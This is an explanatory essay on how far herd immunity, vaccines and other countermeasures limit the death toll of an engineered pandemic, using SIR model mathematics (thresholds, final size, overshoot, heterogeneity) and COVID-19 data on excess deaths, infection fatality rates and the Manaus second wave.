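# How far herd immunity and countermeasures limit the death toll of an engineered pandemic

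## Which quantities decide how many people a pandemic kills?

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe that people have deliberately altered or built. Some writers on AI and biotechnology think a pandemic caused by one could kill billions or end the human species. Others think immunity, changes in behaviour and medicine rule out anything close to that, and they point to COVID-19, which reached nearly every country and killed well under one percent of humanity.

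Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, concluded that the risk of a disease causing human extinction is probably very small but above zero. They thought it was small because the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every countermeasure, meaning anything that reduces infection or death, such as vaccines, drugs, protective equipment, cleaner air, distancing and closed borders. Evolution may also work against pathogens that kill too many of their hosts. They put the risk above zero because disease has wiped out a few animal species and come close to wiping out some human communities.

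Much of this disagreement comes down to the size of three numbers.

### The death-toll identity

The number of people a disease kills directly is a product:

deaths = population × attack rate × infection fatality rate

The number of people a pandemic kills equals the population multiplied by the attack rate and the infection fatality rate (IFR). The attack rate is the share of the population infected during the epidemic, and the IFR is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die. This equation is true by definition, but using it to predict a death toll requires estimates of these quantities.

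The first year of COVID-19, when few people had been vaccinated, is a convenient example. The world population was about 7.8 billion. *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2* (Barber, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 13.7% of people had caught the virus by 1 October 2020 and 24.1% by 15 February 2021, which suggests roughly a fifth around New Year. A fair round number for the IFR is 0.4%. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) estimates that the median across countries fell from 0.466% in April 2020 to 0.314% at the start of January 2021.

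7.8 billion × 0.20 × 0.004 ≈ 6.2 million deaths

Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, offer a check, because counting them requires no test results or judgement about the cause of each death. Working with the World Health Organization (WHO), Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 4.47 million for 2020 in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated 5.89 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. The product is a little above both, partly because many people who caught a fatal infection in late December did not die until January. The match is also less independent than it looks, because Barber and colleagues derived their infection counts partly by dividing deaths by an IFR, so multiplying those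 counts by an IFR was bound to give a number near the original deaths.

Ayoub, Mumtaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of global SARS-CoV-2 infection exposure, infection morbidity, and infection mortality rates*, used quite different values in the same equation. They estimated that only 12.56% of the world had caught the virus by the end of 2020, with an IFR of about 0.11%. Those two figures give roughly 1 million deaths, fewer than the 1.79 million that countries had reported by then. One likely reason is that they took their death rates for each age group from Qatar and corrected separately for poorer health care elsewhere, so the headline IFR is probably too low to use on its own.

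Excess deaths are also an imperfect measure. The expected number of deaths comes from a model of earlier years, and when Msemburi and colleagues changed how they calculated that baseline for Germany, their estimate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 dropped from 195,000 to 122,000. The total includes deaths that the virus caused indirectly, such as by disrupting health services. It can even be negative, as in New Zealand, which had fewer deaths in those two years than past trends implied.

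When a disease circulates for years, people can catch it more than once. Barber and colleagues estimate that by 14 November 2021 there had been 3.80 billion SARS-CoV-2 infections among 3.39 billion people. Montenegro had about 110 infections per 100 inhabitants, although a tenth of its population had never been infected. An attack rate that counts each infected person once cannot exceed 100%, so it leaves out reinfections, which can cause further deaths.

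### Where contagiousness comes in

The identity has no separate term for how contagious a pathogen is. Contagiousness works through the attack rate. Epidemiologists measure it with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody has changed behaviour. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out the simplest standard model, in which everyone is susceptible, infectious or recovered. There,

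R0 = β / γ

where β is the rate at which an infectious person would pass the infection on in a fully susceptible population, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. If a typical case infects one person every two days and stays infectious for six days, R0 is 3.

As the epidemic goes on, some contacts are with people who have already recovered, and others never happen because people stay at home. The effective reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects at a given moment, after immunity and precautions have lowered it from R0. If half the population is immune and behaviour is unchanged, an R0 of 3 becomes an effective number of 1.5. The epidemic grows when the effective number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Herd immunity means that enough people are immune to bring it below 1. In the model that Huang and Morris describe, the epidemic dies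 out without infecting everyone.

A high R0 does not by itself mean a high death toll, since a pathogen can infect nearly everyone and kill almost nobody. The IFR has to be high as well, and it depends on the population as well as the pathogen. For COVID-19 before vaccines, the estimates in *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* run from 0.0023% at age 7 to 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90. National IFRs differed by a factor of more than 30, and the age make-up of populations accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the countries with survey data. For that reason the identity is more accurate when applied group by group:

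deaths = sum over age groups of (people in group × attack rate in group × IFR in group)

Two countries with the same overall attack rate can have very different death tolls if the virus gets into care homes in one and stays mostly among students in the other.

### Why early case fatality rates mislead

In the first weeks of an outbreak, nobody knows the IFR. Newspapers and officials quote the case fatality rate (CFR), the share of people diagnosed who die. It is usually higher than the IFR because mild infections go unnoticed. By the end of 2021, countries had reported 287 million COVID-19 cases and 5.4 million deaths to WHO, a CFR of 1.9%. Barber and colleagues estimated that the IFR up to November 2021 was 0.4% and that testing had detected only 6.9% of infections. The gap between the two rates would have been wider if health authorities had not also missed many deaths.

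*Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains two errors that bias early estimates of the case-fatality risk (CFR) in opposite directions. The sickest patients come to hospital and get tested first, which raises the estimate. Deaths lag behind diagnoses, which lowers it while cases are growing fast. In the paper's worked example, reports of deaths arrive three weeks after reports of cases, and the epidemic doubles every two weeks. Cases therefore grow by a factor of 2^(3/2), about 2.8, during the delay, and the estimated CFR is too low by the same factor. A disease that kills 10% of diagnosed patients would appear to kill about 3.5%.

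Both errors have occurred in practice. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, the running ratio of deaths to cases understated the final CFR of 17.2% (302 deaths among 1,755 cases). Statisticians can correct for the delay. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* does so using data available by 27 March and estimates a CFR of 18.1%, with an uncertainty range of 10.5% to 28.1%. For COVID-19, the larger problem was missed mild infections. *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020* gives estimates as high as 12% at the epicentre and about 1% in less affected areas, and warns that undetected cases might be inflating them. Six months later, the national CFRs in WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) still ranged from under 0.1% to over 25%, while antibody surveys, which detect past infections, including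 undiagnosed ones, suggested an IFR of 0.5% to 1%.

Multiplying that 12% by the world's population in February 2020 would have given a prediction of more than 900 million deaths. The calculation is wrong because it uses a CFR from one overwhelmed area in place of the IFR and assumes that everyone on Earth catches the disease.

### Four sizes of outcome

People arguing about pandemics often conflate outcomes that differ by a factor of ten or more. The table below compares these outcomes for today's population of about 8.3 billion. The last column gives the IFR each outcome would require if half the world caught the disease.

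| Outcome | Deaths | Share of today's population | IFR required at a 50% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions dead | 10 to 100 million | 0.1% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| A tenth of humanity dead | 830 million | 10% | 20% |
| Billions dead | 2 billion or more | 24% or more | 48% or more |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion, or all but a remnant too small to recover | 100%, or very nearly | Impossible |

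COVID-19 belongs in the top row, with 14.83 million excess deaths in its first two years by the estimate of Msemburi and colleagues.

A disease could kill half of humanity with a middling attack rate and a very high IFR, or the reverse, but to kill everyone it would need both to be 100%. Even a disease that infected 99% of people and killed 99% of those infected would leave about 165 million alive. So a good argument against extinction may not rule out billions of deaths, and evidence that a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions is poor evidence that one could cause extinction.

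The term "global catastrophic biological risk", common in this literature, does not correspond to any single row. The most widely used definition, written by Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, covers events leading to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and the private sector could not control even by acting together. A shorter version from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) covers any biological development that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilization. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), Yassif, Korol and Kane of the Nuclear Threat Initiative emphasize severe damage to civilization that might endanger its long-term survival.

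None of these definitions includes a number of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths and reserved "existential risk" for total extinction. A hundred million is 1.2% of today's population. A writer can therefore warn of a global catastrophic biological risk without expecting billions to die, and showing that billions would not die does not refute that warning.

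### Which factor each limit acts on

Immunity lowers the attack rate by leaving fewer people to infect, and distancing lowers it by reducing contacts. Isolation reduces the population term, since a community that the pathogen never reaches isn't counted. New Zealand came close to this with its borders closed. Barber and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of its people had caught SARS-CoV-2 by November 2021, against 43.9% worldwide.

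Treatment lowers the IFR. The median national IFR fell by about a third during 2020, before vaccines, which suggests that doctors got better at keeping COVID-19 patients alive. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers' model allowed the IFR to fall or level off over time but never rise.

Vaccines can reduce both the attack rate and the IFR. COVID-19 vaccines protected strongly against death and less well against infection, according to *Unexposed populations and potential COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths in European countries*. Because the two factors multiply, even a vaccine that only halved the attack rate would prevent 95% of deaths if it also cut the IFR by 90%. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that the IFR in England fell by more than 90% in every age group between early 2021 and February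 2023. Vaccines were not the only cause, since many people also gained immunity from infection and new variants replaced the old ones during that period.

The factors also affect one another. A high attack rate raises the IFR if so many people fall ill at once that hospitals run out of beds and staff. Distancing that only slows an epidemic can therefore save lives, even if the same number of people eventually catch the disease.

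Some deaths fall outside the identity because a pandemic can kill people who never catch the disease. *Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand* cites an estimate by Chan and colleagues that 17% of the 375,235 excess deaths in the United States in 2020, or about 64,000, were indirect. The share might be far larger in a much deadlier pandemic. *No Place to Hide* describes a chain in which health care collapses, essential workers are missing, supply chains break down and famine follows, with a final toll that could far exceed deaths from the disease. COVID-19 is a poor guide to how likely that is, because farms, power stations and ports kept working throughout in most countries. Immunity and medicine would limit such deaths only by keeping enough people healthy to run those services.

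## How far does herd immunity limit the number infected?

Herd immunity limits a pandemic's death toll by lowering the attack rate. In the simplest epidemic theory, the limit on the attack rate depends only on R0, and two short formulas give it.

### Why epidemics turn down

A century ago, people usually explained the end of an epidemic in one of two ways: it had run out of people to infect, or the microbe had grown milder. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end without either. The simplest form of their model is the one that Huang and Morris describe. Epidemiologists call it the SIR model because people are susceptible, infected or removed, and removed people can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. If S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, then

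dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each line gives how fast one group grows or shrinks. New infections occur at the rate βSI because a contact spreads the disease only when one person is infectious and the other is susceptible. Infected people move to the removed group at the rate γ. As before, R0 is β/γ.

The model is very simplified. It assumes that everyone is equally susceptible and mixes at random, one infection gives permanent immunity, nobody changes their behaviour, and nobody is born.

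The second line can also be written as I(βS − γ). It is positive, so the epidemic grows, as long as S is larger than γ/β, which is 1/R0. Once the susceptible share falls below 1/R0, the epidemic shrinks. The share of people who are no longer susceptible at that point is the herd immunity threshold:

threshold = 1 − 1/R0

At an R0 of 3, each case infects one other person on average when two thirds of the population have caught the disease. After that the epidemic declines, even though a third of the population has never had it.

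The 1927 model was more general than these three equations (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025, *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*). It allowed infectiousness to vary over the course of an illness. The formulas for the threshold and the total number infected also hold in that version.

### How many people catch the disease in the end

To find the total, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

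dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S)

Integrating this shows that the quantity S + I − ln(S)/R0 stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so it equals 1. At the end nobody is infected, so I is 0. If z is the share of people who caught the disease, the susceptible share at the end is 1 − z, and the result is the final size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

An intuitive argument gives the same result. Suppose a share z of the population catches the disease and each infected person exposes R0 people at random. The average person is then exposed R0·z times, and the chance of never being exposed is exp(−R0·z). With an R0 of 2 and 80% infected, the average person has 1.6 exposures and a 20% chance of having none, which matches the 20% who escape infection.

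Because z is on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. The table gives the results for three textbook values of R0.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Share infectious when the epidemic passes it | Final size | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 27% |

The final size rises steeply when R0 is just above 1, from about 18% at an R0 of 1.1 to 58% at 1.5. Kermack and McKendrick found that an epidemic in a population slightly above the threshold leaves it about as far below the threshold as it started above. They thought this sensitivity might explain why large epidemics sometimes break out with little apparent cause. Herd immunity protects very few people from infection at higher values of R0, with only 0.7% escaping at an R0 of 5.

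Living far from the first case does not protect people in the model either; it only delays infection. Inaba (2023) describes a theorem, first stated by Kendall: if the disease can spread from place to place and R0 is above 1, the share infected is at least the final size everywhere. Diekmann and colleagues note that a population escapes if it has no contact at all with the infected one.

### Overshoot

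The last column of the table shows the overshoot, the infections that occur after the epidemic passes the threshold. The overshoot happens because many people are still infectious at that point. At an R0 of 2, 15% of the population is infectious when the epidemic peaks. Each infectious person infects almost one other at first and fewer later, and another 30% of the population catches the disease before transmission stops.

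Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2024) stress in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* that a population is safe if it reaches the herd immunity threshold by vaccination, but still in danger if it reaches the threshold during an outbreak.

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that overshoot in the SIR model can never exceed 29.84% of the population. The proof is short. Overshoot is the susceptible share at the threshold, 1/R0, minus the susceptible share at the end, which they call S∞. The final size equation gives R0 in terms of S∞, so substituting it leaves only one unknown:

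overshoot = (S∞ − 1)/ln(S∞) − S∞

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the number of people infected after the peak is largest when S∞ is 0.1664, which corresponds to an R0 of about 2.15. At a higher R0, more people catch the disease in total, but so many catch it before the peak that fewer are left to catch it afterwards.

The 29.84% is a limit on overshoot alone. In the epidemic that reaches it, 83% of people catch the disease.

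The bound on overshoot held in every version of the model with vaccination that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and they roughly estimated overshoot in the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, at about 30%. *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence* (Nguyen, 2023) analyzes a model in which infections depend more steeply on the number of susceptible people. The maximum overshoot in that model was almost the same, 29.6%, but overshoot stayed large over a wider range of R0.

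### When people differ

Real people differ in how easily they catch a disease and how many others they meet. The people most at risk tend to catch it first. Once they are immune, those still susceptible are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner than the simple formula predicts. The 2026 paper *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* proves that, in its model, an epidemic infects the most people for a given average susceptibility when everyone is equally susceptible.

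However, the same paper shows that the uniform population can have the smaller epidemic if the two are matched on a different average.

Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd Immunity Under Individual Variation and Reinfection*, derived formulas for the lower threshold. They measure variation by ν, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and assume that it follows a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve. If people differ in susceptibility,

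threshold = 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + ν²))

If people differ in how many contacts they have, 2ν² replaces ν² in the formula. The effect is then stronger, because sociable people are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. At an R0 of 3, a ν of 1 lowers the herd immunity threshold from 67% to 42% for differences in susceptibility and to 31% for differences in contacts. A ν of 2 lowers it to 20% and 11%, respectively.

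Vaccinating people at random lacks this advantage because it does not reach the most exposed people first, so the threshold is still 1 − 1/R0 if vaccinated people do not change their contacts.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers disagreed widely about the size of this effect. The usual estimate of the threshold was about 60%. In *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*, Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2021) cite another estimate of about 40% and calculate a threshold of 5% or 9%, depending on which published measure of variation they use.

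Those very low figures depend on a strong assumption by Oz and colleagues that the people who spread the virus most were also the most likely to catch it, in exact proportion. The measures came from data on superspreading, in which a small minority of cases cause most infections. If people differ only in how infectious they are, the threshold does not change, because only average infectiousness matters in the equations of Diekmann and colleagues. Much superspreading may also be due to chance, such as being infectious on the day of a crowded party.

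Another objection is that people's habits change. Someone who meets many people one month may stay at home the next, so an epidemic can pause because the people who are most sociable at the time are immune, then resume when others become more sociable. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) cites a paper that attributes a temporary slowing of COVID-19 to these changing differences in sociability rather than to herd immunity.

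The pattern of contacts also affects how many people are infected. Bootsma and colleagues cite an example in which household structure raises the herd immunity threshold. They also argue that a varied population generally has no single threshold, because the share infected when the epidemic starts to decline can depend on where it started. Oz and colleagues built two networks in which the numbers of people infected by each case looked identical. In one, 99.995% of the population caught the disease, and in the other almost nobody did.

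The course of COVID-19 is also evidence against a threshold of 5% or 9%. Barber and colleagues estimated that 43.9% of the world had caught the virus by November 2021. Even an R0 of 6 would raise those thresholds only to 8% and 14%, and overshoot would at most roughly double them. Fading immunity and new variants could account for some of this large gap.

More moderate effects are easier to believe. In the models from *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026) that best match the data, outbreaks without further precautions infect about 20% to 35% of the population, well below the result for a uniform population. But differences between people did not fully explain why Germany's winter wave of 2020–21 infected only about 9%. The textbook final size is therefore probably too high for most real epidemics, but R0 alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

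### What precautions change

Precautions lower the number of people each case infects, which temporarily lowers the herd immunity threshold. In *Importance of suppression and mitigation measures in managing COVID-19 outbreaks*, Hochberg (2020) simulated an epidemic in a country of about 70 million people. With measures that cut the reproduction number from 3 to 1.2, about 30% of people eventually caught the disease, compared with the 94% that the final size equation gives for an R0 of 3. The epidemic took 585 days after the hundredth case to reach 95% of its eventual infections, compared with 85 days without measures.

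That protection lasts only as long as the measures do. If 31% of people are immune and life returns to normal, each new case infects 0.69 × 3 ≈ 2.1 others, and a second wave can begin.

Without a vaccine, temporary precautions in the SIR model can at most prevent the overshoot. At an R0 of 3, they could reduce the share of people infected from 94% to 67%, but no further, because with fewer people immune, the disease could spread again if someone reintroduced it after the precautions ended. In simulations by Oz and colleagues, a lockdown that began around when the epidemic passed the threshold prevented much of the overshoot. According to Diekmann and colleagues, people becoming more cautious as cases rise would have a similar effect. But timing a lockdown this way requires knowing the threshold, and published estimates of it during COVID-19 differed more than tenfold.

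Precautions can achieve much more if they last until a vaccine is available, because people can then become immune without catching the disease.

### When immunity fades

The final size equation describes a single epidemic with permanent immunity. If immunity fades, removed people become susceptible again and the disease may never disappear. It can instead settle into an endemic equilibrium, in which it persists at a roughly steady level as people lose and regain immunity.

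Diallo, Ezzinbi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, proved that when immunity is temporary and R0 is above 1, their model has exactly one equilibrium in which the disease persists. At that equilibrium, the susceptible share of the population is 1/R0, so each case infects one other person on average. In their simulations, the disease reached the equilibrium in waves, each smaller than the last.

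For example, suppose R0 is 3, people are infectious for six days and immunity lasts a year on average. At equilibrium, a third of people are susceptible and about 1.1% are infected at any time, so the average person catches the disease about every 18 months.

Immunity can also be partial from the beginning. Montalbán and colleagues use σ for the risk of infection after recovery, relative to the risk for someone never infected. If σ is below 1/R0, the disease dies out and some people never catch it. If σ is above 1/R0, the disease persists and everyone eventually catches it repeatedly. At an R0 of 3, immunity would have to prevent at least two thirds of infections for the disease to die out.

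Even permanent immunity may not eliminate a disease, because babies are born without it. Kermack and McKendrick studied this in a sequel, *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932), which added births and immigration to their model.

Herd immunity therefore sets no fixed limit on the number of infections over many years. The death toll depends on whether later infections are as dangerous as the first.

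### The formulas contain no term for lethality

Neither the threshold formula nor the final size equation includes the share of infected people who die. In Kermack and McKendrick's model, people leave the infected group "by recovery or by death", and γ combines the two rates. The equations treat the dead and those who recover with lasting immunity the same way because neither group can catch or spread the disease again.

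Some accounts of the model, such as *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, assume that the disease kills nobody, while Diallo and colleagues count the dead as removed. Both approaches lead to the same kind of final size equation. Diallo and colleagues also include hospital wards and intensive care, but how long patients stay there does not affect the total number infected.

Lethality can still affect the number of infections indirectly, because patients who die quickly may have less time to infect others, which would lower R0. But for a given R0, the formulas give the same number of infections whether nearly everyone recovers or nearly everyone dies.

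Kermack and McKendrick illustrated their model with a plague epidemic on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. At least 80% to 90% of reported cases were fatal, so they used weekly deaths to approximate the rate at which people left the infected group. Their curve peaked at 890 deaths a week and then fell, roughly matching the records. This match is weak evidence for the model, since plague reached people through rats and fleas, and Kermack and McKendrick warned that none of their assumptions strictly held. But the outbreak shows that an epidemic can end by itself even when most known patients die.

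An epidemic can end by itself as the number of susceptible people falls, but most people will live only if the IFR or the attack rate is also low.

In one respect, the dead may protect others less than the immune do. Infectious people use up some of their contacts on immune people, who cannot catch the disease, but have no contacts with the dead. This makes no difference if survivors meet fewer people because the population is smaller. But if they meet as many people as before, more of those contacts will be with susceptible people, and the standard formula will underestimate the number infected. Bootsma and colleagues describe both patterns of contact, and others in between.

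The final size equation always leaves some people uninfected, however high R0 is, but this does not prove that a population would survive. Kermack and McKendrick warned that their equations do not strictly hold once few people are left. They also thought that if a population kept growing for a long time before an epidemic struck, the epidemic could cause its "almost complete extinction".

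## What did COVID-19 show about immunity and death tolls?

Researchers measured infections, immunity and deaths more closely during COVID-19 than in any earlier pandemic, so it is the best available test of herd immunity theory. It is also the main evidence in arguments about how bad a worse pandemic could be.

### How many people died

Countries had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but many deaths went undiagnosed or unrecorded. Three teams made the best-known estimates of the true toll, and all had to fill large gaps in the data.

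WHO first estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, which Msemburi and colleagues later refined to 14.83 million. They had monthly national death records from only 100 of 194 countries, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region. For most of the others, they predicted deaths with a statistical model, using factors such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of positive tests, lockdown rules, temperature, and rates of heart disease and diabetes.

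India accounts for about a third of their total and much of the uncertainty. They estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there (range 3.31 to 6.45 million), using death records for 17 of its 36 states and territories. The Indian government's figure was 480,000, according to Fortune's *COVID-19 true death toll is likely triple the official count* (2022).

The Global Burden of Disease team at the University of Washington first published a higher estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years, in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The team later revised this down to 15.9 million, with 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021.

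The Economist found death records for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people, so it used machine learning to estimate deaths for every country and day. An early version of the model gave 18.0 million deaths by late December 2021, with a range of 12.9 to 21.0 million. Our World in Data's *17 key charts to understand the COVID-19 pandemic* reports results from a later version, which gives about 15 million by the end of 2021 and 27 million by August 2024.

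WHO has since extended its estimate to 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021 (*World health statistics 2026*, 2026). It puts deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above the expected number, which implies roughly 3.5 million excess deaths that year. After these revisions, all three teams put the toll of the first two years at about 14 to 16 million.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths, with range where available | Share of 7.8 billion people |
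|---|---|---|---|
| Msemburi and colleagues (WHO) | 2020–2021 | 14.83 million (13.23 to 16.58) | 0.19% |
| Global Burden of Disease, first estimate | 2020–2021 | 18.2 million (17.1 to 19.6) | 0.23% |
| Global Burden of Disease, revised estimate | 2020–2021 | 15.9 million | 0.20% |
| WHO, 2026 revision | 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | 0.28% |
| The Economist | January 2020 to August 2024 | 27 million | 0.35% |

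Even the highest of these is about one person in 290. Some countries fared much worse than average. Msemburi and colleagues estimated that Peru had 97% more deaths than expected over the two years. In the revised Global Burden of Disease estimates, Bulgaria had the highest death rate of any country and lost about 1% of its population.

Estimates that count only deaths caused directly by the virus give a similar total but a different pattern over time. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates 18.0 million such deaths from 2020 to 2023. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reports new WHO figures of 5.3 million direct deaths in 2020, 9.4 million in 2021 and 0.9 million in 2023.

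These figures are hard to reconcile with WHO's own excess deaths. In 2020 the direct deaths outnumber the excess deaths, which is possible if lockdowns prevented deaths from influenza and road accidents. In 2023 there are 3.3 million excess deaths but only 0.9 million direct ones. WHO attributes most of the gap between excess and reported deaths that year to a decline in testing, but its direct estimate already allows for missed diagnoses. Part of the problem may be the baseline, which is a forecast of normal deaths from pre-2020 data and becomes less reliable each year. The estimates for 2020 and 2021 are therefore more reliable than those for later years.

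### How deadly an infection was before vaccines

Researchers estimate the IFR by comparing deaths with the number of past infections that antibody surveys reveal. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* combines 2,073 of these surveys with estimates of total deaths from the virus.

The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age. An infected 30-year-old had a 0.057% chance of dying, and the risk was about 18 times as high at 60 and 350 times as high at 90. As a result, some of the highest national infection fatality ratios (IFRs) in July 2020 were in rich countries with old populations: 2.1% in Portugal, 1.8% in Japan and 1.7% in Spain. After adjustment for age, Peru had the highest IFR, at 0.9%, and Japan was no longer in the top five. Countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa generally had the lowest IFRs even after this adjustment.

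The infection fatality rate (IFR) varied with more than age. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated the IFR in New York City in spring 2020 at 0.06% for people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% for those over 75. Infected New Yorkers under 65 were more likely to die than infected people of the same age in most of the other places studied. Portugal and Spain had high IFRs for their age structure despite good hospitals, perhaps because the virus spread widely in care homes.

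Estimates of the average IFR differed by a factor of about three. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) found a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after correcting for the types of antibody each survey tested for. This estimate is probably too low, because it relies on recorded deaths and many countries missed a large share of them. Our World in Data gives 0.7% for 2020, but that figure draws on early studies, many of them from richer countries with older populations. Both estimates are far below the IFR of 20% that a disease would need to kill a tenth of humanity at a 50% attack rate, which is about 30 times the higher estimate.

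### The second wave in Manaus

In 2020, the usual estimate of the herd immunity threshold for COVID-19 was about 60%. Manaus, a city of about two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, seemed to have passed it. A severe first wave peaked there in the spring and subsided, and cases stayed fairly low for months even as people resumed much of their normal lives.

Buss, Prete and colleagues (2021), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested stored samples from blood donors for antibodies. The share with detectable antibodies reached 44% in June and then fell, because antibodies fade. After correcting for the fading and for infections the test missed, they estimated that 76% of the population had caught the virus by October.

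A second wave followed in Manaus within months, and hospitals ran out of oxygen. In *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence*, Sabino, Buss and colleagues (2021) reported 3,431 COVID-19 hospital admissions in the first 19 days of January 2021, up from 552 in the same days of December. They offered several compatible explanations for the resurgence.

One explanation is that the 76% was too high. Blood donors are not a random sample of a city, and much of the estimate came from the correction for fading antibodies. If only half the population had caught the virus and R0 was 3, each case would infect 1.5 others once people resumed their usual habits, enough for a second wave. On this view, the first wave ended partly because people were careful, or because the most exposed had caught the virus first.

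Another possible explanation is that immunity had weakened. By December, seven or eight months had passed since most of the first-wave infections, so some people may have become susceptible again.

The third is a new variant, later called Gamma, which appeared in Manaus in late 2020 and soon caused most infections there. *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil* (Faria, Mellan and colleagues, 2021) estimated that Gamma was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier variants, and that an earlier infection gave only 54% to 79% as much protection against Gamma as against those variants.

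In a rough calculation with the simple model, if 76% of people are fully immune and R0 is 3, each case infects 0.72 others and the epidemic shrinks. If a new variant doubles R0 to 6, each case infects 1.4 others, so the epidemic grows even though nobody has lost any immunity. If past infection also prevents only 70% of new infections, each case infects 2.8 others, almost as many as the 3 that the original virus would infect in a population with no immunity.

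The Gamma variant best explains the timing of the second wave, which took off as Gamma spread. How much of the wave was due to reinfection is less certain. If fewer people caught the virus in the first wave, Gamma could have caused the second with less ability to evade immunity, so the estimate of that ability depends on the first wave's disputed attack rate.

Manaus was an extreme case of a worldwide pattern. The second year of the pandemic killed about twice as many people as the first, even though more people were immune and vaccination had begun. Msemburi and colleagues attribute the steep rise in deaths in mid-2021 almost entirely to India. At the peak of that wave, total deaths across WHO's South-East Asia region were more than double the expected number. Anyone who took the end of the first wave as a sign of lasting herd immunity would have badly underestimated the death toll.

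### Why the virus stayed but deaths fell

Montalbán and colleagues showed that a disease dies out under partial immunity only if that immunity prevents enough infections. It must prevent two thirds of infections at an R0 of 3 and five sixths at an R0 of 6. New COVID-19 variants made this harder by raising R0 and by infecting people who were immune to older variants, and fading immunity made it harder still.

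By 2022, the share of people with some immunity was well above any herd immunity threshold that researchers had proposed in 2020, but the virus continued to spread. *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence and Incidence of Primary SARS-CoV-2 Infections Among Blood Donors* (Jones et al., 2023) reports that an estimated 96% of Americans aged 16 and over had antibodies from infection or vaccination by the third quarter of 2022, and that about 70% had been infected.

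The result resembles an endemic equilibrium but is less steady than in the model, because each successful new variant suddenly makes many people susceptible again.

Immunity made COVID-19 infections much less deadly, even though it did not stop them. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that 0.97% of infections in England were fatal in January 2021, 0.11% in November 2021, 0.06% in April 2022 and 0.10% in February 2023.

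Most of that decline came before Omicron, the variant often credited with making COVID-19 mild. At the time, Delta, which WHO describes as more lethal, was replacing earlier variants. Vaccination and earlier infections are therefore likelier causes than a milder virus, although full hospitals may also have made the IFR unusually high in January 2021.

Immunity can protect against death for longer than against infection because it has several parts. Antibodies can stop an infection at the start, but their levels fall and new variants partly escape them. Memory cells last longer and can respond later in the illness, before it becomes severe, as Our World in Data explains.

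The death toll stayed high for a time after the IFR fell, because so many more people were catching the virus. *Beyond death counts*, which covers 28 European countries, reports about 452,000 excess deaths in 2020, 563,000 in 2021 and 422,000 in 2022. The number did not drop sharply until 2023, when it fell to 104,000.

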